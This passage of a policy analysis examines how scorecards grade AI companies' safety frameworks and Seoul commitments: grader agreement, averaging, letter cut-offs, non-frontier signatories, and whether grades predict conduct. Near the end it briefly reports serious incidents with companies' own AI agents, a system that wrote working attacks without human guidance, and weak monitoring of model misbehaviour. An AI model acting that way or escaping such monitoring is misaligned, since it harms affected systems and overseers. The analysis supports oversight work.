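A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce. As an example, two invented graders score twenty frameworks on two yes-or-no items:

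| | "Is there a threshold?" | "Is there an outside audit?" |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 9 | 1 |
| Both answer no | 6 | 14 |
| Only the first grader answers yes | 4 | 3 |
| Only the second grader answers yes | 1 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 71% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.14 |

On the threshold item, the first grader answers yes for 13 of the 20 frameworks (65%) and the second for 10 (50%). If they had assigned those answers at random, they would be expected to agree 50% of the time (32.5% both yes and 17.5% both no). They actually agreed 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

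On the audit item, they agree just as often, but nearly every framework fails, so two graders who wrote "no" on almost every line without reading would also agree most of the time. (A low kappa does not always mean careless graders. When nearly all companies fail an item, two or three honest disagreements are enough to sink it, so a scheme should publish the plain rate as well.)

Of the five schemes, only the White House study by Wang and colleagues reports a rate of agreement between scorers, and none appears to report a kappa. Wang and colleagues called their 75.6% agreement "substantial", but a common convention uses that word only for a kappa above 0.6. If both scorers awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, their kappa was about 0.51.

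Even 0.51 may overstate the rubric's reliability, because the thirty items differed so much in difficulty. On average, 8.5 of the sixteen companies passed an item, with a standard deviation of 4.9 across items. Two scorers who knew only how many companies passed each item, and picked those companies at random, would have agreed about 69% of the time. The real scorers closed only about a fifth of the gap between that figure and perfect agreement. This is a rough estimate, since it relies on the final pass rates and not the scorers' first answers. But it suggests that the scorers agreed more on which items were easy than on which companies had met them, and the ranking depends on which companies met them.

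The other schemes offer less information about how closely graders agree. SaferAI has no independent scores to compare. The Future of Life Institute could publish an agreement statistic for each domain without revealing any reviewer's grades. A weighted kappa would be ideal because it treats a B against a C as a smaller disagreement than a B against an F. Alaga and colleagues recommend recruiting more than twenty experts, if possible, for any survey that uses their rubric, and they suggest reporting the variance of the grades along with the average.

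### One number from four dimensions

SaferAI's total is a plain average of four dimension scores. The same published scores give different results if a grader uses the geometric mean or counts only the weakest dimension. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, and a very low score lowers it more than it lowers an average.

| Company | Average (%) | Geometric mean (%) | Weakest dimension (%) |
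|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 32 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 33 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 23 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 16 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Naver | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Anthropic leads on the average because it scored 49% for governance, 14 points more than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores are more even, so it comes out narrowly ahead on the geometric mean and clearly ahead on the weakest dimension. xAI drops from the middle of the table to joint last because it scored only 5% for risk treatment. OpenAI would also lead on a weighted average if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest shared equally among the other dimensions.

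The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre discuss this problem in their 2008 handbook on composite indicators, which are single scores built from several measures. With an average, a high score in one area can make up for any failure in another. A geometric mean allows less of this. The weakest-dimension rule allows none between dimensions, but it ignores three quarters of the evidence. Under that rule, xAI could double its scores for the other three dimensions and gain nothing, and a single mistake in scoring its worst dimension would decide its rank.

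Alaga and colleagues decided against a single overall score because it would lose important nuances. In their table of invented grades, one framework gets an A for transparency and two Bs, but a D for credibility and an E for feasibility. If A is worth 5 points and F is worth 0, its seven grades average exactly a C, which would hide the fact that outsiders can fully understand the framework but the company probably can't carry it out.

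### Making up for a missing halt promise

The OECD and JRC handbook also notes that weights in an average act as exchange rates between items, whatever the grader intended. In SaferAI's total, a company that scores 50% for its halt promise and then deletes it loses about 1.6 points. If the same company improves its coverage of the main known risks from 25% to 75%, it gains 2.5 points. A company that made both changes would therefore raise its total score.

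Even if only the weakest dimension counted, OpenAI could delete its halt promise and remain roughly level with Anthropic at the top of the table. The promise is one of fifteen criteria in the dimension for risk analysis and evaluation, so deleting it would lower OpenAI's score for that dimension from 28% to about 21.5%.

A strength should make up for a weakness only if it serves the same purpose. SaferAI lets outside verification replace a detailed description of security measures, which is reasonable because either gives outsiders reason to believe the model is secure. The halt promise applies when a company's safeguards are inadequate. A risk committee or a clear explanation of the thresholds may be valuable, but neither keeps a dangerous model off the market then unless someone is obliged to stop.

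Better safeguards are a harder case, because they make a company less likely to need to halt. Suppose one company has made no promise to halt, and its safeguards prove inadequate for one dangerous model in ten. A second company's safeguards prove inadequate for three in ten, but it has promised to halt whenever that happens. If the second company always keeps its promise, it releases no unsafe models, while the first releases one in ten. If it keeps its promise only half the time, it releases 1.5 in ten, and the first company is safer. Strong safeguards can therefore outweigh a promise to halt, but only to the extent that the promise is unreliable.

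A grader judging the quality of a framework can therefore justify letting strong safeguards partly make up for a weak commitment under paragraph IV. She can't justify this when judging whether a company kept the Seoul commitments, because the companies made the promise in paragraph IV in addition to the one about mitigations in paragraph III.

She could also impose a cap, so that no framework without an adequate halt promise scores above, say, 25%. But the total would then depend heavily on one disputed score. SaferAI's highest mark for halting is 50%, and xAI shares it despite its hedged wording. A cap for companies below 50% would not affect xAI, while a cap for companies at or below 50% would apply to all twelve. Publishing the halt score beside the total seems better, at least until graders agree on what counts as a promise to halt.

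### Where a C+ begins

The Future of Life Institute needs cut-offs to turn its averages back into letters. On the usual American scale a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F nothing. An average of 2.66 is very close to a B-, but Anthropic got a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is very close to a C+, but it got a C. Both results fit a rule of rounding down:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
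|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute doesn't state a rounding rule in its account of the grading, but it calls the scale values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company has to reach 2.7 to earn a B-. The institute's web page lists values only for whole letters, and no rule based on those alone could produce a C+. Rounding down also matches the grades in two earlier editions: all eight in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which uses the same scale, and all seven in the Summer 2025 edition. Rounding to the nearest letter would have changed 13 of the 24 grades across the three editions.

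Converting Anthropic's six published domain letters back into numbers gives an average of 2.55, below its published overall score of 2.66. The rebuilt average is lower than the published score for all nine companies, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. Rounding down to a letter grade explains this if the institute calculates the overall score from the unrounded domain averages. If it rounded to the nearest letter, some of the rebuilt averages would probably be higher than the published scores.

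One of the institute's headline findings depends on its strict rounding rule. The institute reports failing grades for three companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe, as a sign that inadequate safety is a global problem. If it rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would fail. The reviewers' opinions of xAI and DeepSeek would be just as low, and the institute could still make its point with the scores.

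Cut-offs also distort changes over time. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and its grade went from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 but its grade stayed at C, so a reader who saw only the grades would conclude that only OpenAI had declined.

A reader who sees only the letter grades can get the order of two companies wrong. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same grades in every domain except governance, where Z.ai has an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Alibaba Cloud looks slightly safer from the letters, but Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher. The gap is too small for either order to mean much, which is a good reason for the institute to publish the scores alongside the letters, as it does.

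### A fixed standard or a curve

The Future of Life Institute grades companies against absolute standards, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. On a curve it would earn an A, because a curve gives the best performer an A and the worst an F, however good or bad the group is.

Grading on a curve would hide changes in a company's own score. The institute reports that Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. But Meta would have come fourth even with its old score, because the companies just above it in December had fallen. Z.ai stayed in fifth place although it lost 0.24 points. If every company weakened its promise to halt by the same amount, no grade on a curve would change.

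Grading on a curve does have the advantage of removing differences in strictness between graders. On a curve, SaferAI's 33% and the institute's C+ for OpenAI's framework would look nearly the same, because both ranked it second among the companies they had in common. With absolute grades, a lower score could reflect a worse company or a stricter panel. Seven of the eight companies graded in both December and July scored lower the second time. They may well have become less safe, but the panel and the indicators had also changed, so the scores alone aren't proof.

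SaferAI's peer ceiling is a compromise that measures each company against the best provisions companies have now. On this measure, Anthropic's score rises from 34% to 63%. This gives a fairer idea of what a company could do today and doesn't force anyone to fail. But the ceiling falls if the company with the best provision deletes it, so an industry-wide retreat would make the remaining companies look better. The relative score should therefore accompany the absolute score, not replace it.

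Absolute standards can shift as well. Under GovAI's rubric, part of each grade depends on whether the company's effort matches the stakes, so a framework that earned a B for modest models could deserve a D, unchanged, once the models become dangerous. Alaga and colleagues also separate credibility from current best practice. They suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A grader who took that as the gold standard could not give an A to any company still training them.

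## Grading companies that do not build frontier models

A scoring scale for safety frameworks works best on companies that build the models those frameworks are written for, and several Seoul signatories probably don't. In AGORA's copy, the commitments cover only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Samsung and Nvidia are mainly hardware companies. IBM, Inflection AI, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute develop models, but none of the six is among the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. If such a company publishes no safety framework, a grader has to decide whether it broke its commitment or was never required to publish a framework.

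### Two readings of the scope

Read literally, the commitments impose no duty on a company without a frontier model. The signatories undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. A company with no such models or systems has nothing to demonstrate. The definitions at the end of the text support this reading, because they limit every mention of a model or system to frontier ones.

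Read literally, though, "the most advanced models" would cover only the company with the best model that month, and that company would be free of its commitments as soon as a rival overtook it. A sensible grader would allow some margin, such as any model within a year of the leader, but the text doesn't provide one. It also doesn't specify whether a company has to be at the frontier when it signs, when the framework is due, or when it releases a model.

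On the opposing reading, every signatory promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, since the promise applies to all the listed companies and sets no conditions. The UK government announced it as a commitment from sixteen companies, and stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also agreed to the halt promise. An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, described the deal as a commitment by companies to write responsible scaling policies, and welcomed the Technology Innovation Institute's signature. Stelling and colleagues appear to share this reading, since they list the institute and Inflection among the companies that have published nothing "despite their commitments".

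Signing also gives a company some reputation for safety whatever it builds, so even a phone maker on the list benefits. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project argued that governments and civil society must stop companies from profiting from the reputation that safety promises bring while failing to keep those promises.

The literal reading seems stronger on most points, but the opposing reading seems stronger on publication. It makes little sense to accuse Samsung of failing to test a frontier model it doesn't have. But paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, so a company that waits until it reaches the frontier to start writing them is already late. A signatory could have dealt with both points on one page by explaining how it knows it isn't at the frontier and what it will do if that changes.

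The White House faced the same problem in 2023. Wang and colleagues report that its July commitments covered models more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies signed that September, among them IBM, Cohere and Nvidia, the scope became models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so a new IBM model would be covered if it was more powerful than IBM's previous best. This wording makes clear who is covered, but it also requires tests for weapons risks on models that may be far too weak to help anyone build a weapon. The Seoul text, eight months later, returned to defining the frontier by the whole industry's models.

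### Four ways to grade them

Two invented companies, Harbour and Quarry, both make phones and train small language models. Both signed in Seoul. Quarry has published nothing, and Harbour has published this:

> None of our models is near the frontier. Every six months we run our best model on the same public tests as the leading models and publish the scores. If it scores within 10% of the leader, we will publish thresholds for severe risks before we train a larger model. Our head of research is responsible for this.

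| Treatment | Harbour | Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Failing grade for having no full framework | F | F |
| "Not applicable" | No grade | No grade |
| Reduced list of four items: a capability test, published results, a named role, a plan for severe risks | 3 or 4 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
| Conditional item: "Does the company commit to specific steps if it reaches the frontier?" | Met | Not met |

A failing grade applies the deadline as written, but a reader who sees Quarry's F beside the F of a company with a powerful model and no safety plan will think the two companies are equally worrying. "Not applicable" avoids that, but somebody has to decide which companies get the label, and a company that starts training much larger models may keep it too long. Neither option gives Quarry any reason to write what Harbour wrote.

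METR's template *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* could supply the items for the other two treatments. It is meant for developers whose models are not yet at the forefront of capabilities and risk. The first part contains preliminary evaluations that need few resources, a threshold for general capability and "pre-hazard" thresholds. A separate part covers frontier measures and sets thresholds for hazardous capabilities. A grader could take the reduced list from the first part and base the conditional item on the move to the second.

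Scores from a reduced list aren't comparable with scores from the full list, even though they look it. Harbour might get 100% on four easy items while Anthropic gets 34% on SaferAI's 65 hard ones, so the two lists need separate tables. The conditional item has a different weakness, because a company gives up almost nothing by making a promise about a distant situation. Such a promise should count only if its trigger is measurable and the company reports how close it is to that trigger. Harbour's statement passes, but "we will act responsibly if our models become more capable" would not.

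The conditional item seems the best of the four for judging compliance, because it tests the part of the pledge that still matters for a company behind the frontier. The grader should record separately that the company missed the deadline for a framework.

### Six out of sixteen, or out of thirteen

How graders treat companies that do not build frontier models can change the overall result. The Midas Project found that six of the sixteen original signatories had fulfilled every component of the pledge. IBM, Samsung and Inflection were almost certainly not among the six, since none had published a framework for severe risks.

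| How the three companies count | Fulfilled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Left out | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| As having fulfilled the pledge, because it asks nothing of them | 9 of 16 | 56% |

The last row closely resembles what Wang and colleagues did when they gave full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio to companies whose models produce neither.

A grader who excludes companies must apply the same rule to those that did well. Suppose she also removes the Technology Innovation Institute and Naver, which leaves eleven companies. If Naver was one of the six, the share is 5 of 11, or 45%. If it wasn't, the share is 6 of 11, or 55%. She could easily remove only the companies that failed, because a company with no framework looks less like a frontier developer than one that has published a policy. To avoid this, she should decide which companies to exclude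 based on their models, before she looks at their results.

### A narrow framework: fault or fit?

SaferAI did not adjust its scoring for a company's type of business, and Naver and Cohere came last. Inflection, which published nothing, has no score. Cohere did more than the six signatories missing from the table, but a reader who looks only at the table could conclude that Cohere is the worst of all the signatories.

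Cohere's score is low partly because it chose to focus its framework on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (Cohere, 2025). The company sells models to businesses, and in its table of harms it rates a discriminatory summary of a job applicant's CV as high in both likelihood and severity. It rates malware as severe but unlikely in a business setting, because employers control how staff use their tools. It says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

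Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication because, in its view, studies of these risks often don't explain clearly how the harm would happen or have a developed way to measure it. Cohere also says that research on biological weapons covers only access to information, leaves out the later steps needed to cause harm, and doesn't systematically compare a language model with other sources such as the internet. That criticism was reasonable in February 2025, but SaferAI gave Cohere no more than 10% on its criterion for justifying exclusions.

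Weak evidence is a better reason to run tests than to have no threshold. Cohere's "bright line" for releasing a model is that it shows no significant regression from earlier versions. Suppose three successive models answer 10%, 20% and 40% of a set of questions about making a dangerous virus, while their scores for bias and security stay the same. All three would pass, because Cohere compares each model with the last one, not with a fixed level of danger. Cohere also promises to keep improving its framework, but it does not say what findings would make it reconsider the risks it left out.

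Not all of Cohere's users are in a business setting either. The company gives outside researchers subsidised access to its models and submits "public models" to benchmarks. In private deployments it cannot see customer data, so it relies on customers to monitor misuse. Cohere also could not easily claim that the pledge doesn't apply to it, because it calls its document a "Frontier Model Framework" and announced it as part of its Seoul commitments.

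Unlike Cohere's framework, Naver's first framework (Naver 2024) divided AI into three tiers. "Hyper-scale" systems had no evaluation cycle for loss of control. "Frontier" systems, those with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years, needed an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Naver postponed the rules for "future" systems until their capabilities were clearer. A separate grid for misuse ruled out deploying systems that combined a special purpose, such as biochemical weapons, with a high need for safeguards.

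This is close to a conditional framework, since the duties increase as the model becomes more capable. The main gap is that Naver set no numerical threshold at which a hyper-scale system becomes a frontier one, though it suggested computing power as a measure of capability. It also didn't place its own HyperCLOVA X models in any tier, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the three-month cycle had ever applied.

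Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, covers services such as search and shopping assistants. How strictly Naver treats a service depends on how much harm it could do, how widely people will use it, and whether it falls in a high-impact area under South Korea's AI Basic Act. Governance is more detailed than before, with a dedicated AI Safety Center and final decisions by the board. But the new framework builds only on the misuse risks of the old one, and omits its loss-of-control category, frontier evaluation cycle and "do not deploy" instruction.

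Much of this better suits a company whose services reach tens of millions of people. Naver says it changed focus because it has put AI into more of its services, it now combines its own models with other companies' models, and the law has changed. These reasons explain why it added rules for services, but not why it dropped the check on frontier models. Using outside models might even make the pledge apply more directly to Naver, because the Seoul text covers frontier "systems" as well as models, and a service built on another company's frontier model is arguably such a system.

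G42, an Emirati technology group, took the opposite approach and published a framework with capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. G42 (2025) tied it explicitly to the Seoul commitments. The framework covers biological risks, cybersecurity and autonomous operation, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). Finance Middle East reports that G42 also plans regular internal audits and a yearly external review. So a company outside the leading group can produce a full framework, at least with expert help like SaferAI's. But it may be a long time before any threshold requires G42 to add safeguards.

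A narrow framework is flawed if the company has no way to notice when it becomes too narrow. Cohere's framework falls short by that test, even if every risk it leaves out is negligible for its current models. Naver's 2024 version partly passes, but the 2026 version seems to no longer do so.

### Mistral's objection

When the news agency AFP asked Mistral AI in July 2026 about its last place in the AI Safety Index, the company replied that the index's framework isn't suited to its approach to developing models. AFP explained in its story, carried by NDTV, that Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, while several of its competitors keep theirs closed.

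Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said he was very disappointed by Mistral's result, especially since Europe had been a leader in AI safety. He said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but the company never answered its survey. His complaint about Mistral's cooperation is fair, but it doesn't address the objection.

Some items suit open models badly. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't protect them from theft or watch for misuse on other people's computers. Testing before release and a promise to halt matter more for open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a danger but can't recall downloaded copies. A fair list for open models would drop monitoring by the developer and add a test of what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

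The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral came last. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai make open models too, and all three scored higher, if only slightly in DeepSeek's case. Making open models doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do in Seoul.

### Promises that DeepSeek and Alibaba never made

The commitments apply to Samsung, which may never build a frontier model, but not to DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed them. A grader checking whether companies kept their promises should therefore include Samsung and leave out DeepSeek, but a grader concerned with risk has good reason to do the opposite.

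The AI Safety Index does some of both. Its Safety Frameworks grades for the four companies without a framework don't show who broke a promise:

| | D- | F |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | Z.ai | Mistral |
| Never signed | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |

These grades are defensible as judgements of safety practice, but the index's indicator for adherence to the Seoul commitments is harder to grade. A low mark would penalise DeepSeek for breaking a promise it never made. If reviewers skip the indicator, though, DeepSeek may do better than Z.ai, which signed the commitments. One solution is to ask whether a company has made a public commitment on severe risks and then whether it has kept it, leaving the second question blank if it has made none.

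DeepSeek might say that it has made a comparable safety pledge. METR points readers to a Carnegie article, "DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises", which describes how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul ones. A grader could hold each Chinese company to the pledge it made, as long as she shows where the Chinese commitments require less.

Of the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai had nearly nine months between signing and the February deadline to write a framework, while MiniMax and 01.AI joined the official list with three days left. Failing those two for missing the deadline would be harsh, but a few extra months would have been enough to write a short framework.

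### Different promises for different companies

Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring the pledge itself, either to each company or to a layer of the AI supply chain, with a clear list of the companies in that layer. They doubt that one set of commitments can suit companies with such different businesses, and cite the duty to secure model weights, which made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The White House did some of this tailoring in 2024, when it collected commitments against sexual abuse imagery. Meta and Microsoft got different duties because they run different platforms.

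For the Seoul signatories, tailoring by role might look like this:

| Role | Example | Possible commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | OpenAI | All eight paragraphs |
| Developer behind the frontier | Naver | Regular capability tests, with full thresholds due before a model reaches a set level |
| Maker of products that contain AI | Samsung | Using a frontier model only if its developer has a published framework |
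| Chip designer | Nvidia | Security of its chips and checks on large buyers, plus the developer's duties for its own models |

Nvidia needs two sets of duties because it also develops models. In cases like this, Wang and colleagues would tailor commitments to the individual company. But companies would then negotiate their own terms, and those with the best lawyers might get the easiest commitments. Tailoring by layer leaves less room for that, but someone has to move a company to a stricter group when its models improve, and the Seoul text does not assign that job to anyone.

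## Whether grading documents measures safety

A company could have a list of duties that suits its business perfectly, score 100% on it, and still release a dangerous model. Whether that is a fault in the list depends on what the score is supposed to measure. There are at least four possibilities:

| What a score might measure | Question | What a grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the company do what it promised? | The promises and a record of the company's conduct |
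| Document quality | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | The framework, and evidence that its thresholds and safeguards are good enough |
| Risk management | How well does the company find and control risks in practice? | Access to staff, test results and internal records |
| Risk | How likely are the company's models to cause severe harm? | All of this, plus the models' capabilities and who uses them |

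A company can score well on its safety framework and still pose more risk than a company that scores badly. Anthropic came first in SaferAI's ranking and Cohere came last, but Cohere probably poses less risk of a catastrophe because its models are far less capable. A company can also comply fully with a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

The graders mostly keep to the first three:

| Scheme | What it claims to measure |
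|---|---|
| The Midas Project's verdicts | Compliance with the Seoul pledge |
| The Midas Project's letter grades | Mostly document quality, with some conduct |
| The White House study | Public evidence of compliance |
| GovAI's rubric | Document quality, and how likely the company is to follow the document |
| SaferAI's ratings | What a framework commits the company to, which is one part of document quality |
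| AI Safety Index | Risk management, or how responsibly companies develop and release AI |
| AI Lab Watch | Risk management, judged by the actions companies take |

None of the rubrics claims to measure risk itself. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that scores in the Future of Life Institute's index don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The index comes closest to measuring risk in two of its six domains. It grades Risk Assessment on tests that companies have run, and Current Harms on outcomes such as benchmark results and incidents. But it treats good benchmark results as a minimum, and its reviewers thought that passing showed little more than "basic functionality".

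Stelling and colleagues connect their scores with safety only conditionally, writing that companies could become substantially safer by copying each other's best provisions, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Whether it does is a question of construct validity, which researchers normally test by checking whether the items cover what matters, whether the scores agree with other measures of the same thing, and whether they predict what happens later.

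### A threshold that is too high

SaferAI's 65 criteria cover many topics, but Stelling and colleagues admit that the criteria score whether commitments are present, not how good they are. In one of their examples, a company sets its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model before release but still earns credit for having them.

Suppose two invented companies, Cliff and Shore, use the same set of virology questions. Cliff promises extra safeguards for any model that answers 40% correctly, and Shore promises them at 95%. Suppose also that a model that scores about 60% or higher can give real help to a beginner who wants to make a virus. If each company trains a model that scores 70%, Cliff adds the safeguards and Shore releases its model without them. Both companies get the same score on a criterion that asks for a clear, measurable threshold. Shore could even score higher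 if it described its test in more detail.

Neither framework contains the 60%, so someone would have to find it by experiment. One way is a human uplift trial, for example, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed for the July 2026 index.

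Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can also earn credit for promising an external audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. The timing of a check matters too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI would still get full credit on an item about whether outsiders test a model before its public release, although its own staff had already been using the model widely.

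The tests themselves may also be inadequate. In the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, one reviewer complained that companies usually don't explain how a test relates to the risk it is meant to detect, and had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint in a June 2025 post titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". If they are right, a company can write a test into its framework, run it faithfully, publish the result, and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

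Some important subjects go unscored because outsiders have no evidence on them. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, so it looks at a quite different subject, how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, so weak security can undo much of what a company scores well for elsewhere. The institute also says its focus on what it can document may undervalue safety culture.

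GovAI's rubric comes closest to testing quality. Alaga and colleagues ask graders to judge the evidence behind a framework's thresholds, so a grader could fail Shore. But the rubric still has no published grades for real frameworks, probably because graders would struggle to agree on them. Two graders can usually agree on whether a threshold exists, but agreeing on whether 95% is too high takes knowledge that few people have and some that nobody has yet. Graders who want defensible scores will tend to choose items about whether something exists.

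### When scorecards disagree

If two scorecards measure the same thing, they should rank companies in roughly the same order. SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch scores Meta 15 points below. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to the two graders counting different evidence, and a third grader's results can be used to check that explanation.

The Future of Life Institute assessed both companies on several subjects. Its domain grades, converted to points on its own scale, show where the two differ:

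| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | C | C- | 0.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | C- | D+ | 0.4 |
| Risk Assessment | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| Existential Safety | D | F | 1.0 |
| Current Harms | C | D- | 1.3 |
| Information Sharing | B- | D+ | 1.4 |

The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is smallest for frameworks, the only thing SaferAI grades. It is much wider for testing, research and disclosure, which AI Lab Watch also grades. For example, in a July 2025 copy of his AI Lab Watch scorecard, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks and Meta zero. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch therefore disagree about these two companies mostly because they grade different things. The remaining disagreement is SaferAI's one-point lead for Meta, which a single debatable score could reverse.

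Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score of the twelve, 41%, for modelling how its models could lead to harm. They also found its promises about monitoring after release more detailed than Google DeepMind's.

IBM's results differ even more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. On the Seoul tracker, IBM most likely got an F. Both results can be right. The index has 100 indicators on topics such as where a company got its training data, how much computing power and energy it used, and how people use the model. IBM answered six that no other company did. The Seoul commitments require thresholds for severe risks and a promise to halt, and IBM published neither. Someone worried about biological weapons would therefore learn more from the Seoul grade than from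 the transparency score, which is more useful to a customer who wants to know what went into a model.

Even scorecards presented as measures of openness can disagree. xAI scored 28% on AI Lab Watch for sharing information about risks, third among seven companies and more than twice Google DeepMind's score. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 points, tied for the lowest of thirteen companies, and the Future of Life Institute gave it a D for Information Sharing. A company can be fairly open about dangers while disclosing nothing about its data. The AI Lab Watch score is also a year older than the institute's grade.

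The disagreement over whistleblowers is harder to explain away, because both graders want to know whether staff can safely report a problem. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture because its framework promises protection to staff who report violations. OpenAI got only 25%, because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising that there will be no retaliation. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was one of only two companies among the nine, xAI not included, to have published a whistleblower policy. It gave OpenAI a C for Governance and Accountability and xAI an F, though that domain also covers company structure. SaferAI's scores may accurately describe the text of the frameworks, but a reader who relied on such narrow evidence to decide which company's staff were better protected could easily get it backwards.

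Agreement between scorecards needs the same scrutiny. SaferAI and the institute's panel both graded the frameworks of five companies, and their rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this, with d for the difference between a company's two ranks and n for the number of companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9

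A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. Only five of the 120 ways to order five companies come this close, so a random ordering would do so about 4% of the time. The match would be decent evidence if the two rankings were independent, but the panel worked from SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

Some disagreements come from mistakes, probably including the institute's 2025 entry for Z.ai's framework, and checking the source resolves them, but it would not resolve the disagreement over IBM.

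### Do grades predict conduct?

If grades measure how well companies manage risk, companies with better grades should behave better afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested this systematically, and some individual cases support it while others don't.

xAI fits the theory, since it fell short on the Seoul tracker and then released Grok 4 without the promised report. It had already missed one deadline, though, so nobody needed a rubric to expect it to miss another.

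Anthropic received top grades, but it did not keep its most demanding promise, to pause even if no other developer did, so the grades were not a reliable sign that its promises would last.

Whistleblowing allows a more direct test, because the Future of Life Institute looks at both the policy and the record. Of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published a policy or shared some details of one. Reviewers found that the record didn't match the policy at all of these except Anthropic. This is the clearest evidence in any of the schemes that a company can have a good document and still behave badly. It isn't conclusive, because some of the cases are allegations and large American companies attract more lawsuits and reporters. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases of retaliation, and the reviewers couldn't agree on whether that deserved any credit.

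In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed serious incidents with their own AI agents, which raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The two companies had the highest grades in the index, which had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the disclosures. The incidents don't by themselves show that the grades are worthless, or that higher grades go with worse safety.

But a count of disclosed incidents depends on how much a company's agents do, how capable they are, and how much the company tells the public. Two more invented companies, Field and Marsh, show the effect:

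| | Field | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks its agents carried out | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious incidents | 5 | 4 |
| Incidents it disclosed | 5 | 1 |
| Tasks per incident | 20,000 | 2,500 |

The public sees five incidents at Field and one at Marsh, although Marsh's agents go wrong eight times as often. Field manages its agents better but causes slightly more incidents in total, so the public impression isn't entirely wrong about how much risk each company poses.

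The companies with the best grades also build the most capable systems, so they have more opportunities for a serious incident. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. If a weaker model tried to break into another company's network, it would probably fail, and perhaps nobody would notice. A company that is open enough to earn a good grade is also presumably more likely to report an incident.

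The index's Existential Safety domain includes an indicator for whether a company can detect and prevent misbehaviour by its own models during internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade in that domain, a D+, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The incidents are unsurprising given that grade, but they are evidence against treating first place as a sign that a company has its systems under control.

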